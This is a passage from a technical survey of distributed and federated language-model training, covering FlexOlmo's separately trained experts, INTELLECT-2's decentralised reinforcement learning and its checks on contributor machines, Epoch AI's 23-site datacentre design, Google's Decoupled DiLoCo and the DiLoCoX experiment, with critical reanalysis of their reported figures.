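Two other papers also stop short of full pre-training. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a commercial platform from Sherpa.ai, federated fine-tuning on uneven data came close to centralised training and beat training at a single institution. *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls federated pre-training of models that handle both images and text largely unexplored. Its method trains only the component that connects an image encoder to a language model, and leaves both unchanged.

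### FlexOlmo: separate training and one merger

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, builds a mixture-of-experts model from parts that different owners train separately. The data stay with their owners, as in federated learning, but training does not proceed in rounds.

1. The organisers train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text and give each owner a copy.
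2. Each owner makes a second copy of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself. The original layers become the public expert and the copy becomes the owner's expert.
3. The owner trains only the new expert on its data, along with a vector that represents the kind of text the expert handles. Everything else stays frozen.
4. The organisers put all the experts into one model. A router compares each token with the owners' vectors and sends it to the experts that match best.

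The owners' experts are trained separately, but each is trained to work with the same public expert. When Shi and colleagues left out this preparation in a small test, the average benchmark score was 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9. The full method scored 46.7, or 47.8 with some extra training of the router on public text.

In the same test, a conventional mixture-of-experts model with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Leaving the data with their owners therefore did not lower the score at equal compute, but the conventional model did better once it had processed as much text as the separate experts. The final FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters and combines the public expert with seven others. It scored 52.4 on average, against 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best competing merging method. The gain over the public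 model is 24%, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 41%.

An owner can later withdraw by having its expert deleted, which removes everything the model learned from that owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little elsewhere. This kind of withdrawal isn't possible with federated averaging, which mixes everyone's updates into the same parameters.

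The experts can still leak their training data. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from its mathematics data, ten times each. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data. As with Photon, none of the data were confidential. The seven "closed" sets were stand-ins such as Reddit posts and computer code.

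FlexOlmo meets the test of purpose for federated learning, since it would make sense even if every owner had a large datacentre. It also needs very little communication, because each owner has to upload its expert only once. An expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, or 8.6 gigabytes at 16 bits, which would take about 19 minutes to upload over a 60 Mb/s home connection. But FlexOlmo doesn't pool computing power, because no owner's machines helped with another's share of the training. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model, more than Pluralis's whole first run.

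Two projects from 2026 build on the design. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrank the experts by keeping only the most important components of the difference between each released expert and the public one. The compressed model had 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion and scored 47.2, compared with 45.5 for the full model. They chose how much of each expert to keep by its scores on the same benchmarks, which probably inflated the compressed model's score, but the compression saves a lot of memory either way.

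Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues extended the idea in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. Freezing everything outside the expert, as FlexOlmo does, worked badly there, so they let some of the shared layers change and averaged them afterwards. Their model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on all the data together. But they trained the router on a 5% sample of the instruction data from every domain. Owners who can't share their data couldn't supply that sample, so this version divides the work of training but no longer keeps the data separate.

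## Reinforcement learning with scattered machines

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures. Much of the computing in this stage goes into writing the attempts, and the machines that write them don't have to exchange anything with one another. This makes the work much easier to scatter than pre-training.

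### Why generation can happen almost anywhere

The best-documented example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained after its pre-training run INTELLECT-1. The company used a method called GRPO, which repeats three steps (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests on the code.
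3. The trainer adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores for their group become more likely, and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, each answer's weight, called its advantage, is its score minus this average, which is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for a correct answer and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for a wrong one.

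Remote machines, called workers, can do the first two steps. A worker only runs the model, so a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes instead of the 320 needed for training. The worker sends back only text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so all 4,096 answers in a round come to roughly 160 megabytes. By comparison, each peer in Covenant-72B had to upload 2 gigabytes per round. Workers can also run at different speeds, and if one drops out, the project loses only its unfinished answers.

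Jaghouar and colleagues say that workers can run on consumer GPUs. This model would need several cards working together, since its parameters would nearly fill two 32-gigabyte cards. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits would save memory, but the project's checks on workers reject answers from a rounded model.

### Training on slightly outdated answers

In the simplest arrangement, the workers wait for the trainer to update the model, and then the trainer waits for their new answers. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids these waits by letting workers generate answers with an older version of the model while the trainer computes the next one. INTELLECT-2 used answers from a version two steps old. The table gives the average times for its two main runs, which had different target answer lengths.

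| Stage | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new parameters to the workers | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Collecting enough checked answers | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Training | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |
| All three, one after another | 58 minutes | 64 minutes |

If the stages had run one after another, the trainer in the run with longer answers would have been busy only a third of the time. With a delay of two steps, the workers had two training steps, or 42 minutes, to receive a version of the model and return their answers. They needed 43 minutes, 14 to receive the model and 29 to return the answers. This fits Jaghouar and colleagues' report that the training GPUs were hardly ever idle. With a delay of one step, the trainer would have spent about as long waiting as working.

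Answers from an earlier version of the model are still useful because a correct solution remains correct after the model is updated. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps did not visibly change how quickly scores rose. The answers in that test were at most 2,048 tokens long, so the result is weaker evidence for large models that write long answers.

Large changes in the probability of single tokens also made training unstable. The trainer makes eight small updates per round, and for each token it tracks the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability at the start of the round. GRPO normally limits the effect of r to between 0.8 and 1.2, but for tokens in bad answers it sets no upper limit. If the probability of such a token rises from 0.1% to 10%, r is 100, and that one token can dominate the update. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore capped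 r at 4 in these cases. Both probabilities in r come from the trainer, so r doesn't correct for the workers' use of an older version of the model.

### Sending out new weights

After every step, the workers need the new parameters (the weights), which take up 62 gigabytes. The trainer splits them into pieces and sends these to relay servers, and workers start downloading before a relay has the whole file. Each worker spreads its requests over several relays, using the faster and more reliable ones more often. It then compares a checksum of the assembled file with the trainer's and discards the file if they differ.

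Internet speed matters at this stage, because sending 62 gigabytes in 14 minutes takes a connection of 590 Mb/s. At 100 Mb/s, the download would take 83 minutes, and the trainer would finish about four more steps in that time. The relays keep only the last five versions of the weights, and the project usually rejects answers generated with outdated ones. Prime Intellect decided against having workers pass the weights to each other, because this would have revealed their internet addresses, which they could have used to attack one another.

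### Discarding uninformative problems

If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. INTELLECT-2's trainer discarded such groups and kept collecting answers until it had a full batch of useful ones.

This can require a lot of extra generation. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 is useful with probability

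1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 0.5, almost every group is useful. The useful share falls to 56% at p = 0.95 and 15% at p = 0.99, where the workers have to generate nearly seven groups for each one the trainer can use.

Before training, Jaghouar and colleagues also removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when trained on a standard set of mathematics problems. Its scores rose clearly once they removed the problems it almost never solved and those it solved more than half the time.

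### Checking that workers ran the right model

Anyone could contribute machines to INTELLECT-2 without permission, according to Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*. A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model, so the project checked contributors' answers with a method called TOPLOC.

As a worker generates text, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's final activations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator later runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. Because the validator has the whole text, it can process all the tokens at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one. The comparison tolerates the small numerical differences between GPUs but detects whether the worker used a different model or a rounded version of the correct one. Making the fingerprints slows a worker by only about 1%,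 and validators need to check only a random sample of submissions.

Workers could cheat in other ways too, and the project had a check for several of them.

| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
| Ending an answer early to save computing | The answer must reach the maximum length or stop where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% |
| Writing with a small model and making fingerprints with the large one | The large model must find the chosen words about as likely as if it had written them |
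| Picking easy problems | The worker's address, the step and its number of earlier submissions determine which problems it gets |

When a submission fails, the project penalises the worker and removes it from the pool.

The scores look less well protected. Workers ran the tests on the code the model wrote and reported the results themselves. Jaghouar and colleagues list a check that reported scores lie within set limits, but none that recalculates them. A worker that ran the right model but reported a wrong answer as correct would apparently pass. Recalculating the score for a mathematics problem would take little compute, so the gap seems fixable.

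### How much of the work the crowd did

INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI, which called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. The INTELLECT-2 acknowledgements list 18 contributors. Even if that list is incomplete, some contributors probably ran many machines. The experiments took two weeks.

Training took place in a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted, and the company also ran the central services that found workers and gave them tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as training in the main runs, and elsewhere give the ratio as about 4. At either ratio, the workers supplied roughly four-fifths of the total compute.

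The ratio is higher than FLOP counts alone would suggest. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the trainer used every token, the workers would do only a third as much arithmetic as the trainer. For a ratio of 4.5, they would have to generate 4.5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 13.5 tokens for every token used in training. Discarded groups may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI also points out that memory speed limits generation, which therefore takes more GPU time than its FLOP count implies, so the ratio may reflect the machines' capacity rather than the operations they performed. That difference would matter under a law that counts compute spent after pre-training.

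Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the work to grow, because models that tackle harder problems will need more attempts for each success. That would let a small trusted cluster use more and more scattered machines. But the cluster must still hold everything needed for training, and someone must first supply a pre-trained model.

### Did INTELLECT-2 improve on its base model?

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. The table shows Jaghouar and colleagues' own results.

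| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

The gains are tiny and in doubt. Kryś and colleagues wrote that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than its base model, citing *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That paper's main comparison covers models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, not INTELLECT-2, so the result may come from the paper's online leaderboard.

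The paper does give good reasons to distrust small gains. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the same tests with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and both AIME 2024 scores in the table are averages of ten runs. The standard error of the difference would then be √2 × 5 ÷ √10 ≈ 2.2 points, the same size as the reported gain. INTELLECT-2's scores therefore don't reliably show that it got better or worse.

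Decentralisation may have had little to do with this. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most attempts to improve small models already trained on reasoning examples brought no significant gain, even though those attempts did not depend on volunteers. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether the cause was decentralised training or a wider problem with reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues suggested that QwQ-32B had already had so much reinforcement learning that it had little room left to improve. QwQ was also less stable to train than a similar model without that earlier training. In their preliminary runs, models tended to collapse some time after step 150, which limits how long training can continue.

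The training was also meant to let users tell the model how long to think. Each answer lost 0.0003 points for every token it was too long or too short, or 0.3 points for a miss of 1,000 tokens, but the model still hadn't learned to keep to the requested length when the runs ended.

### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

For its next model, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 H200s with 400 Gb/s links. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. They first trained it on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, with 16 servers for training and 44 for generation.

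The run extended the asynchronous design. Whenever a new version of the model was ready, the generating servers paused, loaded it and resumed their unfinished answers, so one answer could contain text from several versions. The system discarded answers that involved more than eight versions. Without these mid-answer updates, a step took more than twice the usual 25 minutes.

Slow links alone would probably not have ruled out remote workers. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights are 212 gigabytes and would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's average speed. Workers would have been about two steps behind when they started generating text, well within the limit of eight.

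Other features of the run suggest why one cluster was more convenient. A worker would have needed at least three H100s, or seven 32-gigabyte gaming cards, just to hold the weights. Training on worked examples used all 512 GPUs together, with about 33 million tokens per step, so Prime Intellect needed a large cluster anyway. The programming tasks also required more than 4,000 isolated environments at once to run the model's code safely. INTELLECT-2's workers had run such code on their own machines, but Jaghouar and colleagues warned that more complex tasks would need stronger isolation.

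INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench. GLM-4.5-Air, which another company trained from the same base model, scored 84.6 and 61.5. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but they also include the effect of the worked examples, and INTELLECT-3 started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't show how much the single cluster helped. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralised runs. The software would allow them, because its generating servers work independently and can be spread across several clusters.

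### Work in 2026

Prime Intellect has described an arrangement between these two extremes. According to Nebius' *Prime Intellect*, a cloud provider's account of its customer, Prime Intellect generates answers on every cluster it can get, including machines it hasn't reserved, and trains on those answers in one place.

*ECHO-2* (2026) presents a system that divides the work in the same way. Users choose how outdated the answers may be, and a formula then uses training time, delivery time and the workers' speed to calculate how many workers are needed to keep the trainer busy. Workers help pass new weights to one another, which INTELLECT-2 avoided for security reasons. In experiments with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters over long-distance links, the system cut costs while scoring about as well as strong alternatives. These were system tests, not a community run. *AuroraRL* (2026) also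 aims to make reinforcement learning over a decentralised network cheap and fault-tolerant.

Even with identical weights, two machines can give the same token different probabilities. Senghaas and colleagues found that such differences between their training and generating software could crash a run after several days. They therefore ignored tokens for which the ratio of the two probabilities fell outside 0.5 to 5. A crowd with many kinds of GPU would presumably produce more mismatches, and its reported probabilities might be false. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) proposes a way to remove the mismatch without trusting the machine that generated the text.

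## One organisation training across several datacentres

INTELLECT-2 needed to check its worker machines because strangers owned them. A company training a model across its own datacentres can trust its machines and pay for fast links between sites. Distance still causes delays, though, and hardware failures are frequent when a run uses enough chips.

### What the companies have disclosed

The large laboratories publish little about their multi-site runs. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacentre buildings. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at more than one site but has not said how far apart the sites were. Microsoft has described plans for a network linking its large AI datacentres "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". It was describing the network's purpose,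 not reporting a model trained on it. Microsoft also plans to supply its Fairwater site in Wisconsin with several gigawatts of power. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model split between two datacentres 1,000 kilometres apart.

SemiAnalysis, an outside analyst, describes two main Google regions with several datacentres each, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In the Iowa and Nebraska region, three sites are about 15 miles from each other and a fourth is about 50 miles away, and Google is connecting them with fast fibre. A signal crosses 50 miles of fibre in about 0.4 milliseconds, so for data parallelism such a region is almost like a single campus.

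In 2026 Google introduced Virgo, a network architecture that treats a whole campus of datacentres as one system, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* in Tom's Hardware. Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, chips and optical equipment to link more distant sites, which the industry calls "scale-across" networking.

None of these accounts gives figures for how much of a run took place at each site, or how long the chips waited for data from other sites. The detailed numbers come from a design on paper and from research on much smaller models.

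### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's design uses ordinary data parallelism, in which the datacentres exchange gradients after every training step. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A company would build a datacentre near each plant and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

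Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their theoretical speed, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as the training of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using this compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 6 × 4 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is consistent with that total.

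The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Epoch AI puts the largest useful batch at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has 4.8 seconds for each update.
3. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5% to this, or about 0.25 seconds. The whole run would then take up to five days longer than in a single place.
4. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The switches at all 23 sites together add less than one millisecond.
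5. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 million gigabits. Links of 6 million gigabits (6 petabits) per second between neighbouring sites can carry it in 0.19 seconds.

Delay and transfer together take about 0.22 seconds, which is within the limit. Each link would need the capacity of 30 MAREA transatlantic cables, but would still cost little compared with the datacentres it connects.

| Item | Cost |
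|---|---|
| Burying the fibre, at $53,000 per kilometre | $254 million |
| Fibre and casing, at $6,700 per kilometre | $32 million |
| Optical switches for 23 sites | $120 million |
| Whole network, as rounded by Epoch AI | $410 million |
| Building the datacentres | $90 billion |
| Servers | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.5% to the cost of building the datacentres. Even if Epoch AI has underestimated the network's price tenfold, it would be less than 2% of the total cost including servers.

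### What the design depends on

The batch size matters much more than the price of fibre. Epoch AI extrapolated the batch size from work by Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest useful batch grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. If that rule failed completely and the company could use no more than DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens per batch, each update would take only 0.27 seconds of computing, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would make the run 80% longer. Faster links could not reduce the slowdown to 5%, because the 24-millisecond delay alone is 9% of the computing time.

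A smaller error would matter little. Scaling up from DeepSeek-V3's batch size and amount of training text, the square-root rule gives a batch of about 730 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion. The sites would then need links of about 8.6 petabits per second, which a company could buy for at most a few hundred million dollars more.

In other ways the design is deliberately pessimistic. It doesn't overlap the exchange with computing, and it uses a mixture-of-experts model, which adds to the traffic. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need the same compute but an eighteenth of the bandwidth. Epoch AI also expects that in practice much of the compute would go into reinforcement learning and generating synthetic text, which are easier to spread across datacentres.

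The supply of electricity is less certain. Epoch AI uses spare capacity at gas plants as a rough indicator of the power available nearby, but concedes that these plants probably couldn't supply that much themselves. It also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new datacentres if those datacentres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Utilities may also prefer several smaller sites, since they could more easily find another customer if an AI company went bankrupt.

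Companies may still choose one very large campus. Crusoe, which builds datacentres, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming can grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer networks of sites only above that size.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training that doesn't wait

GPU failures would be a problem for Epoch AI's cluster even if its links were perfect. If each of its 3.7 million GPUs failed once a year, one would fail every 8.5 seconds, which is less time than two training steps take. In ordinary data parallelism, one broken chip can hold up all the others. Google has described an "elastic" method for Gemini 2.5 that continues training without the affected group of chips, but the whole cluster has to pause while it reorganises.

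DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo reduce traffic, but their replicas still wait for one another when they synchronise. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research that removes this wait. It has several "learners", each a group of chips with its own replica, and a central "syncer" that combines their work.

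1. Each learner trains on its own share of the text without stopping. The model is in 24 fragments, and one fragment is due for synchronisation at every step, so each gets its turn every 24 steps.
2. The syncer collects that fragment from the learners that have reported. One learner is enough. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits briefly for others, a delay that the team calls a grace window.
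3. It combines the contributions and makes an outer step with momentum, as in DiLoCo.
4. It sends the new fragment back. Each learner keeps training in the meantime and overwrites its own version when the new one arrives, usually two steps later.

The syncer has to give unequal contributions suitable weights, since a fast learner gets through more text than a slow one. Each learner's weight is

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

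counted since its last update of that fragment. Suppose learner A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens, B takes 12 steps of 1 million, and C, which has lost half its chips, takes 24 steps of half a million. With tokens in millions, their weights are 24, 12 and 6. B and C have processed the same amount of text, but B counts twice as much because its larger batches gave more reliable gradients.

Plain averaging also makes the combined update too small, because the learners' updates point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. If one learner's update is (3, 0) and another's is (0, 3), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of 2.1. The team therefore averages lengths and directions separately, which gives (2.1, 2.1), with a length of 3. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the table of word vectors raised the average score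 on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

A learner that returns after a long failure copies the parameters and optimiser data from a healthy one. It saves any fragments that arrive while it copies and applies them afterwards, so the other learners don't have to stop.

### Breaking the chips on purpose

To test this, the team injected failures into training runs, a practice called chaos engineering. They had only thousands of chips, so they simulated the failures of a much larger cluster. A program scheduled the failures so that each simulated chip failed once a year on average, which with 1.2 million chips meant a failure every 26 seconds. Whenever a simulated chip failed, the real run dropped a matching share of the batch.

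In the table, useful work, or "goodput", is the share of the chips' time spent on training steps. Uptime is the share of time when at least part of the system is training.

| Method | Useful work, 150,000 chips | Useful work, 1.2 million | Useful work, 2.4 million | Uptime, 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% | 59% |
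| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% | 90% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% | 100% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips between them withstand failures as well as one learner with 150,000, because each failure stops only an eighth of the system. The method looks better when measured by uptime than by useful work, because the system counts as running even when seven of the eight learners are down.

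Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% useful work with 27% for data parallelism. The 27% matches the figure for non-elastic data parallelism. Google already has an elastic version that achieves 58%, and compared with that, Decoupled DiLoCo does about 1.5 times as much useful work, rather than more than three times.

All these percentages depend on assumed failure rates and repair times. The simulation also models failures chip by chip, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a power cut stops a whole site at once. But the announcement reports that training continued when the team removed entire learners, which is closer to that case.

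### Is the model as good?

The most thorough comparison used a trillion training tokens and a 5-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. In it, Decoupled DiLoCo had eight learners.

| Method | Simulated failures | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
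| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are too small to mean much. Data parallelism scored higher on the image tests with chip failures than without them, and failures presumably don't improve a model. The team found similar agreement for dense models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models.

Longer training seems to help Decoupled DiLoCo. After 26 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way scored slightly lower on text than one trained with data parallelism (54.4 against 55.1). After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored slightly higher (64.9 against 64.5).

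Douillard, Rush and colleagues also gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models the same further training and concluded that Decoupled DiLoCo had done no damage, but the scores are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the conventional model scored 21.4 and the two Decoupled DiLoCo models scored 18.6 and 18.3. On school mathematics the conventional model scored lower, with 23.8 against 35.4 and 28.7. The two Decoupled DiLoCo models differed by almost seven points in mathematics, which suggests that a single run can't settle whether the method does damage, but the lower knowledge scores are worth testing again.

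Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight in the 2-billion-parameter model, as the earlier DiLoCo experiments would suggest.

### How much bandwidth it saves

According to the announcement, training across eight datacentres needs 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gb/s with data parallelism. These numbers come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model. They seem to be for chips that compute for one second per step and spend 95% of their time computing, since the paper's two-datacentre figures at 95% lead to almost the same values.

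| Method | Two datacentres | Eight datacentres (1.75 times as much) |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 113 Gb/s | 198 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per value | 1.9 Gb/s | 3.3 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per value | 0.49 Gb/s | 0.86 Gb/s |

The method therefore cuts the requirement about 60-fold, and rounding the values to 4 bits cuts it another fourfold. In a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, while rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. However, 2 bits worked well in SparseLoCo, perhaps because of its error feedback.

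In Epoch AI's design, the same scheme would send a twenty-fourth of the model in each 4.8-second step. At 16 bits per value, each site would send about 10,000 Gb/s instead of 6 million. One pair of fibres in the design carries 51,200 Gb/s, so a single pair would be enough. This would save little money, because most of the network's cost is digging and the whole network is cheap anyway. It could save time, though, because a company that needs only one pair might rent it on an existing route instead of applying for permits to dig across several states.

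### One model across four American regions

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model at sites that really were far apart. One of the eight learners was in the Midwest, two were in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Douillard says the connections ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s, which he considers achievable with existing links between datacentres.

Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one datacentre. An average fragment of this model has 500 million parameters, or 1 gigabyte at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it takes between 1.6 and 4 seconds at these network speeds, so if each training step lasts a few seconds, the chips can keep computing while the fragment is sent.

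Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The announcement repeats the twentyfold figure without that warning. The comparison with a single datacentre is more useful and supports the main claim about speed. The evidence about quality comes from the other experiments.

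### Using old and idle chips

Independent learners don't need identical hardware. In one test, four learners used Google's TPU v5p chips and four used another generation, which the paper calls v5e in one place and v6e in another, while the announcement calls it v6e. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of random variation. The model had 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens.

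| What the syncer waits for | Useful work | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| The first learner only | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| The first learner, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually had only one learner's work to combine, and the scores fell sharply. The short wait restored the scores without losing any computing time, because the learners kept training during it.

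The team also tested borrowing idle chips for part of a run, as a company might at night when fewer customers use its services. They began with four learners and added up to twelve more for half of the total compute. With all twelve, half of the work ran four times as fast, so the ideal training time was 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.62 of the original. Decoupled DiLoCo matched this, while data parallelism took 0.80. With only one, two or four extra learners, data parallelism was slower than with none, because adding the new chips took more time than they saved.

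Decoupled DiLoCo's times match the ideal to two decimal places in all four cases, so they may have been calculated rather than measured. The quality scores stayed about the same, which suggests that learners can at least join and leave training without harming a small model. Companies with many ageing or idle chips would gain the most from this.

### DiLoCoX-107B

Claims about how far these methods have come sometimes cite a larger model, with 107 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues used it to test DiLoCoX, a training system developed with China Mobile, which they presented in June 2025. The company 0G returned to the result in March 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive had praised decentralised training on a podcast. 0G's article *DiLoCoX* stresses that the model was trained over ordinary 1 Gb/s connections nine months before the news about Covenant-72B.

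According to the same article, the run used 160 Nvidia A800 GPUs in 20 servers, and software limited the links between them to 1 Gb/s. The limit would be pointless unless the real links were faster, so the test shows how the system copes with low bandwidth, but not how it copes with the varying delays and lost connections of the internet. Unless the servers were in different places, this was not decentralised training.

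DiLoCoX combines several of the techniques already described. It splits the model into a pipeline, lets replicas take several steps between exchanges, and sends each update while the next steps are under way. It also compresses updates by approximating each large matrix as the product of two narrower ones.

0G attributes a 1,000-fold reduction in data to this approximation, at rank 2,048, together with 4-bit values. That seems too high. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, and the two narrower matrices that replace it have 34 million between them, which halves the data. Going from 32 bits to 4 reduces it by another factor of eight, or 16 in total. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from synchronising less often.

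The table shows what each technique contributed.

| Method | Final loss | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |
| DiLoCoX without sending during training | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |

The full system was 357 times as fast as data parallelism over the same slow links, but that is a very weak baseline, since nobody would choose to train a 107-billion-parameter model that way. The share of the chips' capacity it used is more informative. Processing 3,728 tokens per second takes 6 × 107 × 10⁹ × 3,728 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the A800s have the same top speed as the A100, 312 trillion FLOP per second each, they ran at about 5% of it. Orion-100B, a model of similar size, reached 31% over the real internet, so 0G's description of the network bottleneck as nearly invisible is hard to accept.

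The model also learned very little. It trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million words. 0G does not state how many tokens the model processed, but one pass through the collection would give it about one word for every thousand parameters. Its loss of 4.20 corresponds to a perplexity of about 67, compared with 49 for data parallelism. At DiLoCoX's speed, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 18 years.

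0G acknowledges that the run was a proof of concept with simulated links. It had not released the model when it published the article, but it promised to do a longer run with open participation and publish the resulting weights.

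## Training on machines that independent owners contribute

A project that trains a model on other people's machines can't be sure which contributors will stay or whether they are doing the work they claim to do. Community-driven projects have had to solve both problems while their models grew from millions of parameters to tens of billions.

### From volunteers to paid peers

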